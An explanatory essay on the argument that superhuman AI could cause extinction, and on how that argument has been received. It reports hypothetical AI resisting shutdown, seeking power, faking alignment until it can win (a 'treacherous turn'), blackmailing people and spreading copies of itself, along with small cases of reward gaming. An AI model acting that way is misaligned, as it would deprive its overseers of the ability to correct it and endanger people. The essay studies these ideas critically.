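# The argument that AI smarter than humans could cause catastrophe or extinction, and how it has been received

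## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) begins with the claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". The institute, a think tank founded in 2014, works on large-scale risks from technology. It dated the letter 22 March 2023, days after OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released its language model GPT-4. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments requested and more than 100 experts worked on, traces worry about such risks back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of computing. The worry moved into general politics in 2023, and by the end of May the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a second text, which names human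 extinction as a risk.

People often cite the two texts together, as if they made one claim. They don't.

### The March letter

Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI scientists, and the heads of several nonprofits. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer; otherwise, governments should impose one. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety rules that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI work could continue. Because "more powerful than GPT-4" has no obvious unit of measurement, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggests using the total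 computation in a training run.

The remaining demands, which would have outlasted any pause, included new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. As a precedent, the institute cited biology, where scientists halted recombinant DNA experiments and then agreed on rules for them at the 1975 Asilomar conference.

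The letter presents its dangers as four questions: whether people should let machines fill public channels of information with "propaganda and untruth"; hand over every job, even fulfilling ones; build nonhuman minds that could one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"; and risk losing control of civilisation. These worries are very different. Machine-written falsehoods were already easy to find online in 2023, but nobody had seen a machine able to replace humanity. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter, and "existential" appears only in the titles of works in the footnotes and in the names of signatories' institutions.

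The footnotes are just as mixed. The institute cited twelve works in support of the opening sentence. Several are about language models roughly as they were at the time, including *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, and one estimates effects on the labour market. Others are about machines far more capable than any that existed then, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. (Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Bender dismisses the extinction warnings as a distraction.) The institute relied on two papers about GPT-4, one of them by OpenAI, for the claim that AI was already "becoming human-competitive at general tasks".

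Bengio and Russell signed the letter, as did the physicist John Hopfield, who invented an early kind of neural network, Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), and three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Other signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, and its web page for the letter showed 31,810 in August 2026. A few early names were fake because pranksters added them before the planned release.

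A signature is weak evidence of what the signer believes. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause. They heard back from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed. A large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about", in the words of one respondent. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". James Koppel, by contrast, argued that even a 1% chance of powerful AI eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to pursue it. Respondents also raised concerns about misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power. The sample is small and self-selected, so the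 proportions can't stand for all signatories, but it does show that some experts signed the letter without believing in the apocalyptic scenario.

### The May statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

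More than 350 people had signed by the day of release, according to Goudarzi. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom appears among the March letter's prominent signatories. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most current AI, had recently left Google and also signed. Bengio, Russell and Barto signed both texts. Musk and Wozniak did not sign this time, as Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, and neither did anyone from Meta.

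The May statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, told *Fortune* that longer statements can bury their core message and that "people might object to small details". Altman had faulted the March letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The May statement is no more nuanced, but it doesn't call for a pause. Meyer suspected that it appealed to company heads largely because it played up the power of their technology and committed them to nothing.

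The sentence ranks the risk of extinction among the world's priorities, but it gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could sign it, as could someone who thinks extinction more likely than not. A long list of names therefore shows that many informed people take the possibility seriously, but not how likely any of them thinks it is.

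### Three claims of different strength

"Profound risks", "catastrophe" and "extinction" sit on a ladder. Anything that kills everyone is also a catastrophe in the everyday sense, and any catastrophe is a profound harm. So for a given period the probabilities can only shrink on the way up:

P(extinction) ≤ P(catastrophe or worse) ≤ P(profound harm or worse)

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Propaganda and mass unemployment would be enough to make the claim of "profound risks" true. To support the claim of catastrophe, someone has to show how AI could lead to millions of deaths. This could happen without AI smarter than people, for example if a malicious person used AI to help make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help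 novices trying to do this. Extinction is harder to show, because the cause would have to reach everyone, including people in remote places and people who have had time to prepare, or leave too few survivors for humanity to continue.

A reader can therefore consistently accept the letter's first sentence and reject the May statement, but not the reverse, because anyone who thinks AI might cause human extinction must also think it poses profound risks. Arguments go wrong when people confuse claims of different severity. Scams and lost jobs, for example, are no reason to expect extinction, and the risk of the biological weapon remains even if an extinction scenario is refuted.

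### The machines and what might go wrong with them

"Human-competitive", the letter's term, describes AI that performs about as well as people at general tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a similar but less precisely defined term. Its definitions generally describe AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person. Bengio and colleagues define AGI as a hypothetical system that "equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks". The Future of Life Institute's FAQ sets a higher bar, at systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". Because the best in the world are far better than an ordinary worker, two people can agree about everything a machine does and still disagree over whether it is AGI.

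Superintelligence, which goes beyond both, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The institute called for a ban on it in a separate statement in 2025, not in the March letter. By August 2026 the statement had drawn 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the letter.

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to go there rather than to get the coin. The agent was not hostile, and it was too weak to be dangerous. How much misalignment matters depends on what the system can do.

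Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues focus on cases where regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. They distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they stop exercising control, even if no system resists them.

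Either form could lead to disempowerment, in which humans lose control over their collective future, whether or not they die. Usage of the word varies. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks listed "disempowerment" among the "immediate AI risks", alongside misinformation, and treated the threat to human existence as an additional concern. The larger meaning is the relevant one for the argument about machines smarter than people.

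### Catastrophic and existential

A catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, such as millions of deaths, from which humanity could still recover. The possibility of recovery distinguishes it from an existential risk. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called a disaster "endurable" if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it annihilates or permanently cripples them.

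Bostrom (2013) later refined the scheme in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which grades a risk by its scope, from a single person to all or almost all future generations, and by its severity, from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. Existential risks are those with the widest scope and crushing severity. He defines such a risk as one that threatens either to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely or to destroy, drastically and permanently, "its potential for desirable future development". In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and divides the possibilities into extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out.

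If someone used AI to design a pathogen that killed fifty million people, that would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one as long as societies rebuilt. Bostrom notes that the Spanish flu and both world wars barely show on a graph of world population over the last century.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) describes an existential catastrophe in which humanity survives, perhaps in large numbers. Advanced technology lets an oppressive regime seize permanent control of the whole world, and most people who ever live afterwards live badly. Greaves notes that people living under such a regime could not be certain that it was permanent, so if an event is an existential catastrophe only when the future is actually lost, they could never know for sure that one had happened. She still finds that definition reasonable, but she goes on to consider definitions in terms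 of expected value because of a different oddity. Helping somebody across the road might, through an unforeseeable chain of events, bring on a permanent dictatorship a century later, and it seems strange to call the help itself a catastrophe.

In these definitions, "humanity" also has a broader meaning than in ordinary speech. Bostrom uses it for intelligent life that originated on Earth, whatever its species. Ord's focus on humanity is also not meant to exclude other animals or successors to *Homo sapiens*, as a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* shows. Greaves allows that AI could replace humans as the dominant species without catastrophe, provided the replacements were intelligent and sentient in the ways that matter. Most people who read that nonhuman minds might "replace us" would consider the replacement itself a disaster.

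Bostrom puts existential risk in a class of its own for a reason he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He saw a far greater difference between the two wars, because only the war that kills everyone prevents all future human history.

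Bostrom calculates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, each living about a century, the future could hold 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save an expected 100 million lives.

Bostrom's sum assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs, even if the person might never exist. Greaves points out that philosophers dispute this, and that on some views of population ethics it is unclear how bad early extinction would be. People can care about the May statement without settling that dispute, because extinction would kill everyone now alive, which is bad enough on nearly any view. The assumptions matter when someone argues that a tiny chance of extinction should take priority over large and certain harms.

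### Who counts as a researcher

The research community consists of the people who publish research on AI or build AI systems. Hinton and Bengio belong to it, and so does Bender, who thinks the extinction warnings are misguided. Politicians, journalists, forecasters, clergy and the general public are outside it, as are well-known signatories such as Harari and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. Company heads are borderline cases. The Center for AI Safety listed Hassabis and Amodei under "AI Scientists" and Altman under "Other Notable Figures", though all three run companies that build AI systems.

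Members of this community disagree. Hinton and Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed the extinction statement, while Bender mocked it the day it appeared, as Goudarzi reported. Nearly three years later, Bengio and colleagues found that expert views still ranged from considering loss of control implausible to thinking it could end in human extinction. They attributed this disagreement to three things nobody can yet observe: what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

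## How does the argument get from smarter machines to human extinction?

Proponents say that AI will become far more capable than humans, that it will tend to seek power even if nobody wants it to, and that people will deploy it anyway. Several writers contributed parts of the argument over about sixty years, and the first of them thought humanity needed such machines to survive.

### Machines that design machines

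I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good mentioned this condition only briefly, but most later writing about extinction is about what happens if it fails. Even so, he thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

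This reasoning shows who could do the redesigning, but not how fast it would go. Suppose the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Any number of redesigns would then take less than two years in total (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If every redesign takes a year, improvements arrive at a steady pace, and if each takes longer than the last, they slow down. The pace depends on how quickly the easy improvements run out and how long the machines must wait for chips, electricity and experiments.

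Intelligence far above the human level seems possible. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, points out that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at about two billion cycles a second. Signals in the brain travel at hundreds of metres a second, while machines can communicate at up to the speed of light, 300 million metres a second. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, and nobody can copy it. Carlsmith nevertheless puts less weight on a sudden intelligence explosion than many earlier writers did. He argues that rapid improvement matters mainly because it leaves people less time to notice and fix problems.

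### Clever machines with bad goals

The argument assumes that a machine could be much smarter than humans without having good aims. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends this assumption with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner. Similarly, Bostrom argues, even if any fully rational being would act on moral truths, a machine could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

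Carlsmith gives the simpler example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess. As it gets smarter, it will get better at losing rather than start trying to win.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, on which superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Neither version implies that bad goals are likely. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers it a fair objection that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things a mind could want. So the argument also needs a reason to expect machines to have bad goals.

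Stuart Russell argues that the danger arises because people are bad at stating what they want. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read the whole biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because trials on everyone are the fastest way to find a cure. The system is pursuing, without malice, an objective that left out nearly everything else people care about. Real systems have gone wrong in this way on a small scale. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts how researchers who wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top, and it learned to stand the red brick on end instead.

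Even if the objective is specified perfectly, a system can learn a different goal that merely coincided with reward during training. For example, an agent trained to collect a coin kept running to the coin's old location after the coin was moved.

Thorstad doubts that either problem would become severe enough to support the argument. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned, but it would hardly threaten humanity. He also thinks Russell's example is out of date, because language models don't take instructions so literally. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence against the worry that a future machine wouldn't understand what people mean, but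 much weaker evidence about what a powerful system would do, since a system can describe human wishes correctly and still act on something else.

### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

On this argument, a machine with the wrong goal is dangerous, rather than merely useless, because very different goals call for some of the same intermediate steps. Bostrom credits the pioneering papers on this idea to Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He notes that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, but most people file one because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of other things they want.

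He calls his own version the instrumental convergence thesis, and lists five things that would help with almost any final goal:

- **Staying in existence.** An agent that is still around later can do more for its goal.
- **Keeping the same goal.** If someone changes the goal, the agent will stop working towards the present one.
- **Getting smarter.** Better decisions make success more likely.
- **Better technology.** It turns the same inputs into more of whatever the agent wants.
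- **More resources.** Matter, energy and computing power can serve nearly any purpose.

Suppose a superintelligent system wants only to calculate the digits of pi. More computers would let it calculate more digits, but people might switch it off. Bostrom writes that such an agent would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats, and that humans could be both resources and threats. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same point in an aphorism that Gallow quotes: the AI neither hates nor loves people, but it has other uses for their atoms.

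A modest goal doesn't obviously make an AI safer. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, and has no other goals, could make them and then keep gathering equipment forever to check the count. Bostrom does allow for exceptions. Resources may not be worth acquiring for an agent that lacks advanced technology or faces equally strong rivals. An agent might also change its own goals so that others will trust its promises.

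The weak point is the inference that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but that he isn't likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take more time than the money is worth to him and would probably fail. Thorstad says that he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument requires behavior far more extreme than robbing a bank, since many kinds of agent would have to pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. An agent with a single unlimited goal might do that, but one with several goals, including not harming people, might want some power and stop there.

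### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle part of this with mathematics. They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A policy tells the agent what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They defined the power of a state s as

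POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over many possible reward functions, or goals. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. A state therefore has high power if an agent that starts there can do well at many different goals.

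Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state can never leave, so its reward averages ½. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages ⅔, so having the choice gives it more power.

In the theorem, what "most" goals favour is measured across all the ways of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. Suppose one action leads to a set of possible futures that includes a relabelled copy of the futures another action leads to. Then, for any starting reward function, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the action with more futures as favour the one with fewer. Shutdown usually does badly because it is a single state with no way out.

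In the small example world that Turner and colleagues use, the agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter one on the right. It can stay permanently in four states: shutdown, one in the left room and two in the right. If four different rewards are shuffled among those states, shutdown gets the best one a quarter of the time. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the shuffled versions. In a richer world, that share can be far higher. They suggest that perhaps one in a million reward functions would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

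The tendency to avoid shutdown therefore follows from the structure of the environment and not, as some critics had suggested, from imagining that machines are like people. But the proof covers only optimal policies in finite environments with certain symmetries. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal and that designers don't pick rewards at random. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents". According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner has since argued that trained systems do not optimise reward at all, and nobody yet knows whether today's most advanced systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

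Thorstad shows how much depends on the counting by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. Dreamland offers more possible futures than either room, so by the same theorem most shuffled reward functions favour going there. If that is a good prediction of what AI will do, engineers have an easy way to make it retire. If it isn't, because any sensible agent would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another, then we can infer little from the number of states about how agents will treat ordinary shutdown either. The theorem still holds, but it can't be used to predict what AI will do without some account of the goals that training produces.

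### Gallow's random machine

Gallow asks what would follow if we knew nothing about a machine's goals. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives her random desires. Each possible outcome gets a number for how much she wants it, with no outcome favored in advance and each number independent of the others. He then works out what she would choose if she were perfectly rational.

For any two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, so the odds are even between seizing resources and leaving them alone. With three or more options, some become more likely than others, and Gallow finds three tendencies. Sia leans towards actions with more predictable results and, in many decisions, towards keeping her desires as they are. She also leans towards actions that give her more choices later. If she can take one prize today or wait and pick from four others, there is an 80% chance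 that her favourite is among the four, so she will probably wait.

That last tendency resembles power-seeking, but it can also lead Sia to risk her own survival. If she can choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette after which, if she survives, she faces the same choice again, she is more likely to play because playing could lead to more choices. Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or gathering resources. Of Bostrom's five tendencies, his analysis supports only keeping the same goal, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even that one, on the ground that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. When readers asked about plans for gaining power, Gallow replied that such plans have an advantage because there are more of them and a disadvantage because their results are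 less predictable, and that he had "no idea" which effect would be stronger.

This is a serious problem for anyone who says that catastrophe follows from intelligence alone, but less so for someone who expects a particular kind of goal. With random desires, Sia might not want to interrupt her calculation of pi for a moment, even to gain a million more computers. A system trained to get results is unlikely to be like that; if it wants as much as possible of something, more resources will usually help. Gallow assumes random desires only for the sake of argument, and recommends studying what future systems are likely to want, if they want anything.

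### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith set out the argument as six premises and gave each a probability. His argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. The premises cover the period up to 2070, and he estimated each probability assuming that the earlier premises were true.

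| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
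| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives the third premise only 40% because he sees reasons on both sides. Developers select systems for how they behave but don't directly control the systems' goals, and a system might pretend to be better aligned than it is. But training hard against any visible power-seeking might remove most of it, and testing should catch many failures. He is more pessimistic about the fourth premise. If dangerous systems are easier to build and still tempting to use, he expects the least careful companies or countries to use them first and others to follow to avoid falling behind.

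The fifth premise involves a huge jump. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and countries recover from losses of that size. Past disasters have also made people more cautious, as nuclear accidents did with nuclear power. But Carlsmith worries that this damage would have an opponent behind it. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't spread on purpose. A capable AI system trying to spread could copy itself onto other computers, steal or earn money, pay or blackmail people, and take over automated factories and weapons. It could also behave well for years after deployment because open conflict was not yet worth the risk.

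Extinction is only one possible end of this process. Killing or threatening people might help a system overcome their attempts to stop it, but the system could also gain much of its power peacefully, by selling things people want. The 5% figure includes outcomes in which humans survive but lose all control over their future, so people who quote it as the chance that AI kills everyone are misreading it.

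The result moves a great deal with small changes. Somebody a little more worried might put the third, fourth and fifth premises at 60%, 80% and 60%:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.95 ≈ 0.14

That is nearly three times the original answer, although no single number rose by more than 20 percentage points. Someone who thinks events since 2021 have settled the first two premises, and keeps the other four numbers as they were, gets just under 10%. Carlsmith got results from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high values he could imagine himself holding, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised his central estimate to more than 10%. The calculation is most useful for finding out which premises two people disagree about, and for someone at 1% and someone at 40%, these will usually be the middle three.

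### Does a long chain make the risk look too small?

Yudkowsky thinks calculations like this commit what he calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability. If someone splits a conclusion into ten steps and cautiously gives each 80%, the product is 11%, and splitting it further would lower the result. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have come true. If alignment has failed, companies have deployed the systems anyway, the systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, and earlier warnings have not been enough, the next step should seem much more likely than it does today. Finally, the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. For instance, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive to do so.

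Carlsmith accepts the last point and treats his product as a lower bound, to which he would add a percentage point or two for other routes to the same kind of disaster. On the number of steps, he replies that a short argument can leave its conditions unstated, and that some events do require many things to happen. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%, and versions in which he estimated how likely things are to go well. He acknowledges that these checks are weak, because by then he was used to the six-premise answer.

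The 5% estimate could also be too high. Carlsmith notes that his story is "a very specific way things could go", and detailed stories about the future are usually wrong. Most of the people he discusses it with are his friends and colleagues, whom he describes as heavily selected for worrying about AI. So the multiple stage objection is a reason to distrust the 5%, but it isn't enough by itself to show that the true figure is higher.

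### If anyone builds it

Yudkowsky thinks the true figure is far higher. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, the predictable result is human extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with the claim that engineers grow AI rather than craft it. Engineers run a process that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers until a system's outputs score well, instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers what goals the system will pursue. They argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks will make it pursue goals persistently, because persistence helps it succeed, but that those goals may not be the ones its trainers intended. Their main comparison is with evolution, which favoured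 ancestors who sought out energy-rich food and produced a species that likes sweetness and makes calorie-free sweeteners. Nobody looking at early humans would have predicted that, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can predict what strange things a superintelligence would prefer.

The two authors argue that whatever a superintelligence wanted, keeping humans happy and free would almost certainly not be the most efficient way to get it. It would have uses for the energy and material people depend on, and a reason to stop people from building a rival. They don't claim to know how it would win, but a beginner playing a top chess program can also be sure of losing without being able to predict the program's moves.

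The last step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is that people can't learn from a failure to control a superintelligence, because the first failure would kill everyone. Engineers normally make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. With AI, they can practise only on systems too weak to take over, and then their methods have to work the first time on one that is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach once it is in flight.

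*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further than Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that alignment is hard in the way his third premise describes, while Yudkowsky and Soares consider it practically unsolvable with today's methods. He expects failures of growing severity that people may contain and learn from, but they think the decisive failure will come without a usable warning. They also expect no survivors, whereas his catastrophe includes people who survive but lose control. Once someone has built the systems and wants to use them, his remaining premises multiply to about a 10% chance of catastrophe, compared with the near 100% implied by the book's title. The comparison is rough because his systems need only outperform people at some important tasks, while theirs are better than people at nearly everything.

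Much of that difference rests on the comparison with evolution and on the single attempt. The evolution comparison supports the idea that training can produce unexpected goals, but evolution had no engineers checking its work. Carlsmith similarly argues, about an older analogy between humans and chimpanzees, that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas people can control many aspects of how they build AI. He leaves open whether this control is good enough.

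The claim that humanity gets only one attempt is harder to dismiss. One objection is that if systems grow stronger gradually, people will see and learn from many failures before any that could be final. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that lessons from weak systems may not carry over, because a system has a reason to behave while it can't win a conflict and loses that reason once it can. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the common name for this, a "treacherous turn": the system seems aligned in training but shows other priorities once it is deployed and capable enough. Good behavior would then be weak evidence of safety, since a system waiting for its chance would behave like a safe one until it acted. Telling them apart would require looking inside a system to find out what it is after, and even Thorstad, who rejects the larger argument, agrees that current systems are still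 difficult to interpret.

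## What separates near-term harms from speculative catastrophes?

Takeover by a misaligned system is the worst thing people fear from AI, and it has the least direct evidence behind it. Public debate usually separates it from biased software, fraud and job losses. Geoffrey Hinton made this distinction in a 2023 interview with CNN, as the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) recounts in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. He said his worries were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, made the same distinction while arguing the opposite case. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), he used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably, and contrasted them with risks that are "immediate" and "tangible".

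"Long-term" describes when a harm would come, "tangible" how much evidence there is for it, and "existential" how bad it would be. These terms aren't interchangeable, because a distant harm isn't necessarily both enormous and unproven.

### Five cases

Besides timing, evidence and size, it also matters whether a person or the AI is the agent, and who suffers. The five cases below don't divide into the same two groups in every column.

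| Case | When | Evidence | Size | Who acts | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Now | Recorded cases | One lost job at a time, for many applicants | Developers and employers, often without meaning to | Mostly groups that already face discrimination |
| Deepfake fraud | Now | Recorded cases | One person's savings or one firm's money | A criminal | Whoever believes the fake |
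| AI-assisted cyberattack | Now | Recorded cases, but not of the worst kind | From one company to a national power grid | Criminals or a state, with AI doing some of the work | The target and everyone who relies on it |
| AI-assisted pathogen | Possibly within years | Tests of what AI models can do | Up to millions of deaths, or more | A person or group | Potentially anyone |
| Takeover by a misaligned system | Unknown | Arguments and small-scale failures | All of humanity | The AI system | Everyone, including its makers |

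A pathogen made with AI's help is the hardest case to classify, because if somebody released one next year, it would be both a near-term harm and a catastrophe. Even an AI takeover is a long-term risk only if superintelligence is a long way off, which people who expect it within a few years dispute.

"Speculative" fairly describes the evidence in some cases. Grey and Segerie point to a public database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, including biased hiring and lending decisions. The evidence on weapons is more indirect. Kasirzadeh cites a 2022 study by the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals on whether machine learning could help create chemicals similar to the nerve agent VX. The result is worrying, but it came from a research exercise rather than an attack, and it concerned chemicals rather than germs.

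The size of a harm depends on whether we count one incident or all of them. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) was sure that unintentional bias in areas such as recruitment, insurance and lending would cost more than $2 billion a year. That is one person's guess, but it shows how a harm that looks small in each case can be large in total, though still very far from extinction.

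What could help depends on who is acting. A fraudster wants a system that does exactly what he asks, so making AI more obedient to its users would not stop him. Grey and Segerie separate misuse by people from misalignment, and add a third group of "systemic" risks that no single actor intends. Biased hiring software doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. The developer may not have wanted the bias, the software isn't pursuing a plan of its own, and an employer chose to use it.

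The people harmed by AI are often not the people who could prevent the harm. The experts Saeri and colleagues consulted judged users and the public the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and gave most of the responsibility to governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI. An AI takeover would be unusual because the head of an AI company, who is unlikely to lose a job to biased software, would be as exposed as anyone else.

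Some writers would change the distinction between near-term harms and speculative catastrophes, or drop it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against assigning catastrophic risks to a separate discipline. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* recommends using "existential risk" primarily for human extinction, since most of the debate is about extinction. This would prevent some confusion, but it would also draw attention away from permanent dictatorship and other futures in which people survive but have no say.

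### From speculation to record

A speculative harm can become a documented one, as AI-assisted cyberattacks have. Kasirzadeh cites a 2018 warning about them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations and broken into a few. The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. The AI also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found login details that didn't work.

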